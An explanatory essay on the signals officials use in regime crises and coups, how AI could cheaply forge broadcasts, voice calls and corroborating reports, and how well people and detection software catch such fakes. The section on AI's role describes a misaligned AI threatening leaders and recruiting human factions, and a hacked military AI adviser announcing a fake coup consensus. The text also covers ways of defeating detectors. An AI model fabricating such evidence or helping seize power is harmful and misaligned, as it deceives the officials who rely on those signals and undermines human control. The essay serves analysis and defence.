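# Which Signals in a Regime Crisis an AI Could Cheaply Fake, and Which Resist Forgery

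## What is an official deciding when a regime may fall?

A regime crisis is a period when a country's leaders may lose power within days or weeks. Coups, mutinies, mass uprisings and disputed successions can all cause one. To survive one, leaders depend on other people to carry out their orders, such as colonels who move battalions, police chiefs, ministry staff and the engineers who keep state television on the air. Each of them has to decide whether to keep obeying, often within hours and with poor information.

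Niger's capital, Niamey, went through such a crisis at the end of August 2026. Young soldiers mutinied against the ruling junta around midnight on a Friday and fought loyalist troops at the main airport and near the presidential palace, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026). On Saturday morning state television stopped broadcasting live for a time, and it was unclear where the junta's leader, Abdourahamane Tchiani, was. More troops were heading for the capital, and an analyst told AP (2026) that nobody could yet say whether they were coming to help the mutineers or the junta. An officer in a provincial garrison would have had to act on a guess about which side they were coming to help.

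Defection means an official or officer changing sides, refusing orders or abandoning a post. *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (Albrecht and Ohl, 2016) sorts the choices of soldiers ordered to suppress unrest into three groups. They can stay loyal and use force, resist by fighting for the challenger or launching a coup, or exit by going into exile or simply remaining in barracks. Exit is easy to overlook, but it also deprives the government of troops.

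Whether an officer stays loyal depends partly on rank. Albrecht's Washington Post article *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders* summarises the research, which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and witnesses. Senior commanders usually start out loyal because they prefer the modest but certain rewards of their position to a gamble. Their subordinates may feel differently but obey while someone who can punish them is watching. In Bahrain in 2011, nearly all subordinates obeyed. In Syria, the top officers stayed with the government, while conscripts and junior officers deserted as their commanders' grip weakened. In Yemen, General Ali Mohsen held back in the first days, then joined the opposition. His division, whose salaries he paid directly, followed him.

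### Battles, elections and coordination games

Coups are a common form of regime crisis, and about half of them fail. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh investigated why, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. He rejected two older explanations.

Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their politics had little to do with which side they backed in a coup. They were thinking of themselves and the soldiers under them, and for both reasons it made sense to side with the probable winner. This counts against the view that a coup is a violent sort of election, in which officers back the cause they believe in. Singh also disputes the view that a coup is a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. Its best-known proponent is Edward Luttwak, whose handbook on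 the coup d'état dwells on secrecy, speed and tactics. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) summarises Singh's reply that both sides want to rule the country, not wreck it, so they hold back their weapons and tend to surrender or flee once they start losing.

Singh uses game theory to explain a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", in a passage from the book quoted by the political science site Good Authority. Nobody wants to be on the losing side. Officers also dread splitting the army and starting a civil war, as happened in Spain in 1936 when a coup neither succeeded nor collapsed. Singh told the podcast Democracy Paradox, in *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), that some officers say they backed the side that had begun to win although they would have preferred the other.

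Games of this kind can have more than one stable outcome, as Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy group Forethought, explained to Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Before a coup, soldiers may hate the government and still enforce its orders, because each expects the others to do so and to arrest anyone who doesn't. If they come to expect one another to obey the plotters, obeying the plotters becomes the safe course, even if nobody's opinion of either side has changed.

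So the plotters try to make their success look already settled. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Sutton (2016), reviewing the book in *Seizing Power*, describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already gone over. Seizing the national broadcaster is the familiar method. Governments and their defenders can do the same. In Moscow in August 1991, the coup leaders had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but according to Orbach, Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that large numbers of officers and soldiers were deserting the junta. The junta, nearly certain that its troops would not obey, called off the attack on parliament.

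The plotters need to change what is common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. In an example Davidson gave Filan, if two thirds of an army support the president and all know it, they will defeat a rebel third. But if those two thirds are unsure of one another, a rebel tenth can seize the main buildings, silence the key commanders and announce that the army is behind it. Each loyal officer, hearing no objection, may conclude that he is alone. Some plotters call the top commanders into a single room, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. Each commander who stays quiet gives the others more evidence that the claim is true.

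Publicity therefore gives a signal extra weight. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson, 2014) models protests and coups, and finds that elites "overreact" to a protest because it is public. Each learns something from it about the government's standing and knows that the others have seen it too. Publicity can also protect a government. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little, 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived earlier attempts, its relative strength is common knowledge, and officers may hold back however dissatisfied they become.

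There is good evidence that expectations matter in coups, but less evidence that they decide most of them. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, as Orbach complained, although *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* (Aslan, 2020) later found that the theory fitted four Turkish attempts between 1960 and 2016. Singh's statistics rest on two correlates of success, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of past coups, and Sutton pointed out that generals may do better than captains simply because they command more firepower. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by Beth Rabinowitz in The Strategy Bridge, cites the Ghanaian attempt of 1967, in which the plotters controlled the messages but lost when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them. Force can also decide the outcome, as in Niamey, where the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard and held the air base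 for hours, until Russian troops came to the junta's aid on the ground and from the air.

Orbach also objected that Singh leaves out ideology. On 20 July 1944, when German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he lived, and even the plot's supporters began to desert once Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers had started to think the rebels would win, until the emperor ordered his generals to put down the revolt. Ideology clearly mattered in both places, but it seems to have worked largely through expectations, since an officer had to predict how his colleagues would react to news that Hitler was alive or the emperor was angry. The fact that decides which side officers take differs from one country to the next, and a forger would need to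 know which fact it was.

### One officer's sum

Some invented numbers make the choice easier to see. Only their relative sizes matter.

| | Challenger wins | Government wins |
|---|---|---|
| Officer joins the challenger | +10 | −90 |
| Officer stays with the government | −30 | 0 |

Suppose an officer must choose between joining a challenger and staying with the government. Joining is worth 10 if the challenger wins, because he is promoted, and −90 if the challenger loses, because he may face a firing squad. Staying is worth −30 if the government falls, because he loses his career, and 0 if it survives, because his position doesn't change. If p is his estimate of the chance that the challenger wins, joining is worth 10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90 on average, and staying is worth −30p. Joining is better when 100p − 90 > −30p, so p has to exceed 90/130, or about 69%.

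If his estimate is 60%, he stays, because staying averages −18 and joining averages −30. If it is 75%, he joins, because joining averages −15 and staying averages −22.5. In both cases he expects to lose whatever he does, so he picks the smaller loss, whichever side he thinks deserves to win.

If the challenger wants to recruit this officer while his estimate is still 60%, it could triple the reward for victory, from 10 to 30. That would make joining as good as staying, provided he believed the promise. Or it could raise his estimate by a little over nine percentage points, to the 69% threshold, which one convincing report might do. The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. An estimate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and the threshold means odds of 2.25 to 1, so he would reach it after a report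 he considers 1.5 times as likely if the challenger is winning than if it is losing. A more doubtful colleague, at 20%, would need evidence with a ratio of 9.

If the official can also stay in barracks, at a loss of 10 whoever wins, he defends the government only while he puts the challenger's chance of winning below a third. He joins the challenger only above 80%, and in between he waits. For the colleague at 20%, the evidence needed to make him fight for the challenger rises to a likelihood ratio of 16, but a ratio of 2 is enough to stop him defending the government. Plotters can therefore induce inaction with much weaker evidence than betrayal requires, and inaction is often enough for them.

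The estimate also depends on what other officers expect, since they are making the same calculation. If everyone expects the challenger to win, everyone joins and it probably wins, but it fails if nobody joins because they all expect it to fail. Between these extremes, a few defections can raise the estimates of officers who hear of them, and some of those officers then defect too. A series of defections in which each makes the next more likely is called a defection cascade.

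### What officials watch

A signal is anything an official can observe and treat as evidence of who will win. Officials in a crisis watch many signals at once, some of which are harder to fake than others. A reasonable first guess is that words and online activity are easy to fake, and that anything requiring soldiers, money or control of territory is hard.

| Signal | What an official may infer from it | First guess at the cost of faking it |
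|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | Someone has taken power, or kept it | Low |
| Crowds and opinion online | The population has turned | Low |
| Reports of colleagues defecting | The army or the ministry is moving | Low |
| Orders from above | The chain of command still works, or has changed hands | Low, if they arrive as text or voice |
| Payments | The payer has funds and expects to be around later | High |
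| Troops in the streets | Units are obeying someone | High |
| Control of palaces, bases and ministries | Opponents could not or would not stop it | High |

The hypothesis has some theoretical support, because economists have long argued that a signal persuades when a side without the underlying strength would find it too hard to send. Its obvious weakness is that few officials see the tanks themselves. Most see a video or read a message about them, which may take very little effort to produce even when deploying the tanks would take a great deal.

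### Where AI comes in, and whether it would need anyone

AI could be behind the evidence in two different situations. One involves a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman described how such an AI might seek human allies. It could offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind, threaten leaders who refused, and bargain with factions inside states. He compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The conquistadors were too few to win alone, but local groups with grievances against the Aztec empire joined them and made up the overwhelming majority of the force that overthrew it. The Spaniards later subjugated their allies too. An official who received such an offer would face the same calculation as the officer above, and would also have no idea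 whether the AI would keep its promises.

In the other situation, people are in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group or a single leader could use AI to take power or to remove the remaining limits on it. One of its scenarios resembles an automated version of Singh's theory. Most of a country's military personnel have come to rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers hack it, and it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support in the armed forces and is a fait accompli. The officers then take the key buildings with no serious opposition from the rest of the military.

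Both sources also give a strong reason to doubt that this deception would be necessary. Forethought's central worry is that AI systems loyal to one person could replace soldiers and civil servants altogether, and a leader with a robot army has no need to win over colonels. Shulman similarly told Patel that the more an AI can strengthen its allies, the fewer it needs. In his most extreme scenario, humans give an order to a largely automated military, it does not obey, and they can do nothing about it. If power changes hands that way, there is little point in forging evidence for human officials, because their beliefs hardly matter.

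The doubt is decisive if the army is fully automated, but much weaker if it is only partly automated. Forethought wrote in 2025 that replacing soldiers would require wide deployment of AI far more capable than what existed then. It also noted that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson told Filan that secret control of 10% of an army's AI systems could be enough, provided the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. If much of the rest of the army is still human, it will not stay inactive by default, and someone has to persuade its officers to stay in barracks. A misaligned AI could face the same problem if it moved early, and Shulman thought some might, for fear that humans would discover them or that a newer generation of AI would replace them.

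## What makes a signal hard to fake?

A signal is trustworthy when a side that is going to lose would have to give up more to send it than a side that is going to win. An officer deciding whether to stay in barracks might reasonably trust a column of tanks more than a rumour because tanks cost more, but expense alone doesn't make a signal trustworthy.

### Costs that differ between winners and losers

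*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) answers this question for employers, who have to hire people without knowing how productive they are. In its main example, some applicants produce work worth 1 and others produce work worth 2. Education doesn't raise anyone's output, but an amount y of it costs the weaker applicants y in money and effort and the abler ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

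If the employer sets the bar at y*, a weaker applicant ends up with 2 − y* by studying and 1 by not studying, so he won't study if y* is above 1. An abler applicant ends up with 2 − y*/2 by studying, which beats 1 as long as y* is below 2. If the bar is 1.5, for example, studying would leave the weaker applicant with 0.5 and the abler one with 1.25. Only abler applicants clear the bar, so the employer judges everyone correctly.

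Now suppose studying costs everyone y/2. All applicants would study to meet a bar of 1.5, none would study to meet a bar above 2, and no bar would separate the abler applicants from the rest. Spence also showed that applicants with identical costs may all keep buying education even when employers no longer learn anything from it, because employers would assume that anyone without it was less able.

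Suppose that looking like the probable winner of a regime crisis is worth G to either side. A signal separates the sides if it costs the likely winner less than G and the likely loser more than G. If G is 100, a signal that costs the winner 20 and the loser 150 separates them. A signal that costs them 90 and 95 does not, even though it costs the winner far more than the first signal. The first signal also stops working if a rich sponsor cuts the loser's cost from 150 to 60, which is a particular worry when the signal is money.

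The gain from looking strong can also differ between the sides. A side that is already winning may gain little from another show of strength, while for the losers it could decide whether they end up in office or in prison. If looking strong is worth 200 to the losers, a cost of 150 won't deter them.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* argues that the United States has failed to coerce weak states because drones, contractors and a volunteer army have made force cheap for it, so its threats no longer show much determination. Sechser doubted the evidence in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*. Chamberlain counted 19 threats and found that 55% of those made during the Cold War succeeded, compared with 25% of those made afterwards. When Sechser reclassified three doubtful successes, the Cold War figure fell to 27%. He also asked why anyone would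 doubt a country's willingness to do something it finds cheap.

That objection has more force in a regime crisis, because officials want to know how strong each side is as well as how determined. Deploying ten battalions is good evidence of strength if a side can easily spare them because it has a hundred, but a broadcast that is easy to make because anyone can produce it with software is evidence of very little.

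Spence's employer finds out after hiring whether each worker is any good, and adjusts his beliefs until experience stops contradicting them. An officer has few chances to correct his beliefs this way, because he may live through only one or two coups in his career. If a sign became easy to forge last year, he may still trust it as he did before.

### Signs that a side cannot produce at will

The political scientist Robert Jervis had already distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). As Snyder summarises it in *Robert Jervis*, an actor can send signals "on the cheap", while indices are too costly or too integral to the actor's make-up to fake. Spence borrowed both words but used "signals" for things a person can change, often at considerable cost, and "indices" for things a person can't change, such as age.

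An index is a sign that an official in a crisis believes a side cannot produce at will, because it is tied to the fact it shows. If ministers announce that all is calm while their families board flights abroad, the flights are an index of what the ministers expect. Sides often give off indices without meaning to. Sechser suggests that when the United States takes great care to protect its soldiers and shield its public from the burdens of war, it may inadvertently show that its will to win is weak.

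Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices. The more people trust a sign, the more a side gains by controlling it. A government that knows officers are watching the airport can order ministers' families to stay at home, and its opponents can spread pictures of a convoy supposedly on its way there.

Some indices are secure only because they are too expensive or difficult to fake. Spence's example is house ownership, which lenders can treat as an index because hardly anyone would buy a house just to look creditworthy. If faking an index becomes cheap or easy enough, people start to do it. A general's voice on the telephone used to be good evidence that he was on the line, because few people could imitate him to colleagues who knew him well. Voice cloning, which uses AI to generate speech that imitates a particular person, makes that evidence unreliable.

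A forger also doesn't need to fake every index. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational habits affect which indicators observers find credible, so political leaders and intelligence agencies can be expected to trust different ones. If she is right, a forger who knows which indicators a particular general trusts could concentrate on those.

### Paying in advance and putting something at risk

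Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a threat believable. They can sink costs by paying for something, such as a mobilisation, before anyone responds. Or they can tie their hands by setting up a penalty that they will suffer only if they back down, such as public anger over a broken promise. In his model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic that rules out bluffing does not seem to operate in some real crises.

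*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) gives one possible reason why a costly signal can still be a bluff. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also makes their side more likely to win a fight. Bluffing became possible when Slantchev included both effects in one model. Troops in a capital also have both effects, so an officer who sees them has to consider how they change the contest as well as what they reveal about it.

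*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) describes two more kinds of cost. The sender incurs instalment costs later, whatever happens, as with the upkeep of a foreign base. The sender incurs reducible costs up front but can recover some of them by carrying out the threat. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible than a costless one only when they were large, while reducible costs helped even when they were small.

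In a coup, a signal is most informative when the sender faces a penalty only if his side loses. Suppose a general is considering going on television under his own name to back the challenger. He loses nothing by appearing if the challenger wins, but he loses 90 if the challenger fails, because he may be shot. If he puts the challenger's chance at 80%, his expected loss is 18. At 20%, it is 72. If appearing is worth 50 to him, he does it in the first case but not the second, so officers who see him learn something about how he rates the challenger's chances. They learn much less if the government already considers him a traitor, because he has little left to lose. A forger who fabricates the broadcast exposes the general to the risk without sharing it.

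### When free talk is worth listening to

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no effort or money to send and that nobody can verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that such messages can still inform, but only coarsely, because the sender in effect reports a range in which the truth lies. The receiver can expect to do better the more closely the sender's interests match the receiver's own.

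Suppose a garrison commander knows what share of his men would fight. The capital thinks every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely and wants to plan on the true one, while the commander wants it to plan on a figure 10 points too high. In the standard version of the model, he can credibly report only whether the share is above or below 30%, because the capital would expect him to inflate an exact figure. The capital then plans on the middle of the reported range, which is 15% or 65%. A commander whose true share is 30% would like it to plan on 40%, which is halfway between those two figures, so he has no reason to prefer either answer. Commanders with fewer willing men do better by answering "below", and those with more do better by answering "above". If the commander wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, he could credibly distinguish five ranges. If he wanted to exaggerate by 25 points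 or more, the capital should ignore him.

Lecture slides from Columbia University describe a hunt that will succeed only if everyone in a group takes part. Each person says yes or no to the hunt, then decides whether to go. Those who think the hunt is worth joining have no reason to say no, and the others gain nothing by saying yes, so the answers are honest even though a false answer would be just as easy to give. Colonels who would all like to defect could sound one another out in this way. The method fails if one of them is an informer, or if someone else is writing one colonel's answers.

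Even a threat between opponents can be informative if the sender has a relationship to lose. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) argues that states can learn from "costless" threats because a threat may cause a breach in relations that extends well beyond the matter in dispute, which gives a state reason not to make threats it doesn't mean. Similarly, a colonel who tells a minister that his men won't fire on a crowd may lose the minister's trust and his command for nothing if he is bluffing. Someone who forges the message in the colonel's name has no such relationship to protect, so the minister has to establish who sent it before he can learn anything from it.

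### The event and the record

Few officials see events for themselves, so most depend on records, meaning videos, messages and reports of what happened. An event and its record can take very different amounts of effort to produce.

To capture a ministry, plotters need armed people who are willing to risk their lives. Once they hold the building, anyone with a phone can film it for free. Faking that film used to take actors, a set and a good deal of time. With synthetic media (images, video, audio or text that AI has made or altered), a fake can be nearly as easy to make as a real film. Spence's condition then fails for the film, even though it still holds for the capture. An officer across the street can rely on the difficulty of taking the building because he can see it for himself, but one 300 kilometres away has only the film, which is good evidence only if it would have been hard to make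 without taking the building.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of communication into two groups. In one, people can withhold information but can't lie, because others can verify what they disclose. In the other, messages are cheap talk, meaning that people can lie freely. For much of the last century, officials could treat a clear recording as closer to verifiable information. As forgeries improve, an uncorroborated recording becomes more like cheap talk.

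AI has little to add to deceptions that use a real event, as when plotters gather the top commanders in one room and then claim they consented. Missing records can also mislead. The gap in live television during Niger's mutiny did not mean that nothing was happening.

### How far one signal should move an estimate

Suppose an official thinks the challenger has a 20% chance of winning. He sees a signal that appears in 95% of the crises that challengers win and 5% of those they lose. In 1,000 such crises, challengers would win 200, and the signal would appear in 190 of those. They would lose 800, and the signal would appear in 40 of those. Of the 230 crises with the signal, the challenger wins 190, so the official should raise his estimate to about 83%.

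If a forger can produce the signal in 80% of the 760 losing crises where it would otherwise be missing, the forger adds it to 608.

| | Winning crises with the signal | Losing crises with the signal | Challenger's chance of winning if the signal appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forger | 190 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 190/230, or about 83% |
| With the forger | 190 of 200 | 648 of 800 | 190/838, or about 23% |

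The likelihood ratio has fallen from 19 to about 1.2. An official who knows about the forger should hardly change his mind when he sees the signal, but one who doesn't know will put the challenger's chance at 83% when it is really 23%.

The signal's absence is now more informative than its presence. The challenger wins only 10 of the 162 crises in which the signal doesn't appear, about 6%. Seeing the signal raises the official's estimate by about three percentage points, while not seeing it lowers the estimate by about 14, provided nobody is blocking genuine signals.

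Much less forgery would be enough to change what officers do. The doubtful colleague in the earlier example, who starts at 20%, needs a likelihood ratio of 16 to join the challenger but only 2 to stay in barracks. The original signal has a ratio of 19, so it would make him join. If the forger could supply it in just over 1% of the losing crises where it would otherwise be missing, it would be too weak to make him join, but it would still keep him in barracks until the forger could supply it in about 45% of them. A fairly unreliable signal can therefore lead even an officer who discounts correctly for forgery to do nothing.

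In a real crisis, the official can't look up the forger's success rate, so he has to estimate how likely it is that a losing side has the means to fake this signal, would choose to do so, and would go undetected until he has acted.

### Several reports from one source

An official who doubts a single report will usually look for others that agree with it. Suppose each of three reports has a 60% chance of appearing if the challenger is winning and a 20% chance if not, a ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, the official can multiply the ratios to get 27, which would raise a 20% estimate that the challenger is winning to about 87%. If all three repeat one hidden source, the second and third add nothing, so the ratio remains 3 and the estimate should rise only to about 43%.

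He usually won't know whether the reports are independent or share a source, and even a small chance that they share one lowers the estimate considerably. A one-in-ten chance lowers it from 87% to about 70%, and a one-in-four chance lowers it to about 58%. This is because three independent reports would all be wrong in only 8 of every 1,000 losing crises, while three reports from a shared source would all be wrong in 200.

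Even honest reports can share a source, as when five colonels have all heard the same broadcast. Forgery makes the problem worse because a forger wants the reports to look independent. Writing twenty accounts in different styles, with different small details, used to take many people or a lot of time. A language model can do it in minutes, so differences in wording are now weak evidence of different authors. The official needs to find out how each person learned what they reported, and whether any of them saw the event.

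### Four tests

An official can judge any signal in a crisis by estimating four things.

| Test | What to estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost of the event | What a losing side would have to spend or risk to make the thing really happen |
| Cost of the record | What it would take to fabricate the video, message or report that reaches the official |
| Exposure | How likely it is that someone will expose a fake, and whether this will happen before the official has to act |
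| Meaning if real | How much more often the event happens when the side behind it goes on to win than when that side goes on to lose |

The last test matters even when nobody is lying. The Ghanaian plotters of 1967 lost even though they really did control the messages going out to the army.

The risk of exposure can protect a signal even when its record is easy to fake, because the penalty falls only on liars. A forger will either stage the event or fabricate the record, whichever costs less, and must add the expected cost of being caught. Suppose that staging the event costs 150, fabricating the record costs 5, and success is worth 100. If exposure would cost the forger 200 and has a 10% chance of happening in time, the forgery costs 25 on average and is well worth trying. If officials can raise that chance to 60%, the average cost rises to 125 and the forger does better to give up.

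The penalty depends on who is forging. Spence observed that people who enter a market only once or rarely have little reason to build a reputation for honest signalling. A government that expects to survive may worry about its future credibility, but plotters who will soon be either in power or in prison have less reason to. A forger whom nobody can identify may face no penalty. Exposing that forger's lie helps only by stopping it from working, so it has to happen before the officers act.

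## Can people or software recognise AI fabrications?

An officer who can't reach the scene can still examine the recording by eye and ear or with detection software. People are usually somewhat better than chance at spotting fabrications. Software can do much better or no better, depending on the file.

### Voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 people in the United States with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that needed only two short recordings of each speaker. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely gave that answer for two real people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners heard single clips,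 half of them cloned, and judged whether each was real. They were right about 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These listeners didn't know the speakers, and the clips averaged about five seconds. An officer who has worked with a general for years might do better, or worse if he is tired and isn't expecting a fake. Listeners were more accurate with longer and unscripted clips, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. Their follow-up test, with 30 listeners, was too small to separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity.

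More recent experiments give little reason for optimism. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and scored below chance on average. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current speech software can reproduce, and often mistook human callers for machines. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them synthetic. Participants performed above chance on both, but their confidence tracked their accuracy only for faces. An officer who feels certain he recognises a voice may therefore be no more likely to be right than one who is unsure.

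Training may not help much either. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners spotted about 73% of fakes and did only slightly better after hearing examples.

### Video, images and text

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested people on the kind of video a forger might want in a crisis, with one person addressing a camera, a press conference or an interviewer. An estimated 118 participants, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips, half of them fake. They labelled as fake 52.6% of the fakes made with recent generators and 24% of the real clips. The first figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the gap between the two shows that participants could partly tell fake clips from real ones. The exception was clips that LTX 2.3, a freely available model, generated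 from a frame of real footage. Participants called 25% of these fake, almost the same share as for real clips.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the first frame of each real clip of a war, disaster, political event or other crisis, along with a description of what followed. Twenty reviewers then labelled the real and generated clips "real", "generated" or "uncertain". Random guessing would be right a third of the time, or half the time for someone who never chose "uncertain". Reviewers were right 60% of the time when judging fakes and 72% of the time when judging real clips. They recognised only 41% of the fakes from Seedance 2.0, the most convincing generator.

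Only 633 of about 16,000 fakes, or 4%, convinced all five reviewers who judged them, but a forger can make many versions and release only the best.

Other video experiments give similar averages. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 untrained viewers 36 silent clips, half of them real. The viewers were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They identified only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from written descriptions as artificial, and called about half of the real nature scenes artificial. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), average accuracy over 18 videos was 62%, but individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%. *Is this real?* reports that some studies of still faces found accuracy no better than chance, while others found 60 to 65%.

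People did better with politicians' speeches. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 participants for *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024). Barrington and colleagues report that participants were at least 80% accurate with full video and less accurate with audio alone. They also note that most listeners already know such speakers well. A colonel watching his president might benefit from similar familiarity, although these results predate the generators in the 2026 tests.

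Written text offers less to examine than video or audio. A two-line order has no face, voice or lighting to check, and a language model can copy the layout and tone of earlier orders. An official can notice a wrong name or an odd instruction, but correct details don't prove that an order is genuine, because a forger could know them too.

The experiments also show how far an official should trust the impression that a recording looks or sounds real. The likelihood ratio for that impression is the share of real recordings that people accept as real, divided by the share of fakes they accept as real.

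| Experiment | Real recordings judged real | Fakes judged real | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices, single clips | 67% | 39% | 1.7 |
| Silent clips, untrained viewers | 64% | 43% | 1.5 |
| One person speaking on video | 76% | 47% | 1.6 |
| The same, with the most convincing generator | 76% | 75% | 1.0 |
| Crisis footage | 72% | 34% | 2.1 |
| The same, with the most convincing generator | 72% | 52% | 1.4 |

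If an official thinks a video is equally likely to be real or fake, a likelihood ratio of 1.6 raises the chance that it is real to only 62%.

### Detection software

Developers train a detector on many files labelled real or fake until it can separate them by statistical differences that people may not notice. Many image generators, for example, build a picture by enlarging a coarser one, which can leave regular patterns in the fine detail. Video detectors may also measure how the picture changes from frame to frame. The detector gives each file a score, and the user chooses the score above which a file counts as fake. Researchers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real file. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

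*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The AUC of freely available detectors, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, was 45 to 50% lower than on older test collections. One audio detector fell from nearly 100% to 43%. The best commercial products classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio correctly. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

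New generators are one reason for the drop. A detector learns the traces of the generators in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. In tests by Shykula and colleagues, nine detectors that scored 76% to 94% on an older collection scored 44% to 70% on the new videos. Retraining the best of them on clips from one newer generator raised its average from 76% to 82%. Using clips from a second generator instead made almost no difference, and using clips from a third lowered the average to 72%.

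Many detectors handle partial edits poorly because they were built on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout and that the signs will be in the faces. Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and altered faces, and 17% lower when the forger had changed something other than a face, such as an object or the location. Background music also made fake audio harder to detect.

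Compression removes some of the fine detail that detectors depend on, and crisis videos usually reach officials after several rounds of reposting. Liang and colleagues simulated reposting by re-encoding clips, halving their resolution, lowering the frame rate and adding a news badge. Detectors adapted from multimodal AI models found 46% of the fakes before this treatment and 1.4% after it. Adding only the badge to re-encoded clips cut detection from 30% to 14%.

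Some detectors had also learned accidental features of their training data. One, Skyra, appeared to treat a running time of exactly five seconds as a sign of forgery. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers without changing the pictures, Skyra's average accuracy fell from about 69% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

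The best evidence in favour of detectors comes from *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 36 systems on 79 fake and 21 real images chosen for difficulty. A commercial product, Neural Defend, caught about 99% of the fakes and correctly passed 18 of the 21 real images. Always answering "fake" would have given 79% accuracy, and only three of the 36 systems beat that. One of those three labelled 19 of the 21 real images fake.

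A "real" verdict from Neural Defend would be strong evidence if the detector performed this well on the file an official was checking. But a test on 100 still images can't establish that it would perform this well on a reposted video from a new generator. A forger with access to the detector could also test each fake on it and discard those it caught.

### Watermarks and signed records

Developers can mark AI-generated files deliberately, so that detection doesn't depend on accidental traces. When a generator creates a file, Google's watermarking system, SynthID, adds a signal that is too faint for people to notice but that matching software can find later. Sarfraz and colleagues note that Veo 3 adds this mark, so software might identify clips that most of their viewers took for real footage.

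A valid SynthID mark is good evidence that a participating AI system made or edited at least part of the file. It doesn't show that the event never happened, since someone may have used AI to sharpen a genuine photograph. A missing mark shows very little, because the forger may have damaged it or used a generator that doesn't add one. Barrington and colleagues expect scammers to move to unmarked services for this reason.

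Signed provenance records are meant to show where a file came from and what has happened to it since. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A camera or editing program calculates a short digital fingerprint of the file, then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint and a record of the file's history. Anyone can check the signature. If someone changes the file afterwards without signing a new record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

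A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed this record and that nobody has altered the file since. The official still has to decide whether to trust the signer, especially in a coup, because plotters who seize a broadcaster may also seize its signing equipment. A missing record is again weak evidence, because many cameras don't sign their files and websites may strip the record. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that both systems depend on voluntary adoption and offer no protection against unmarked material.

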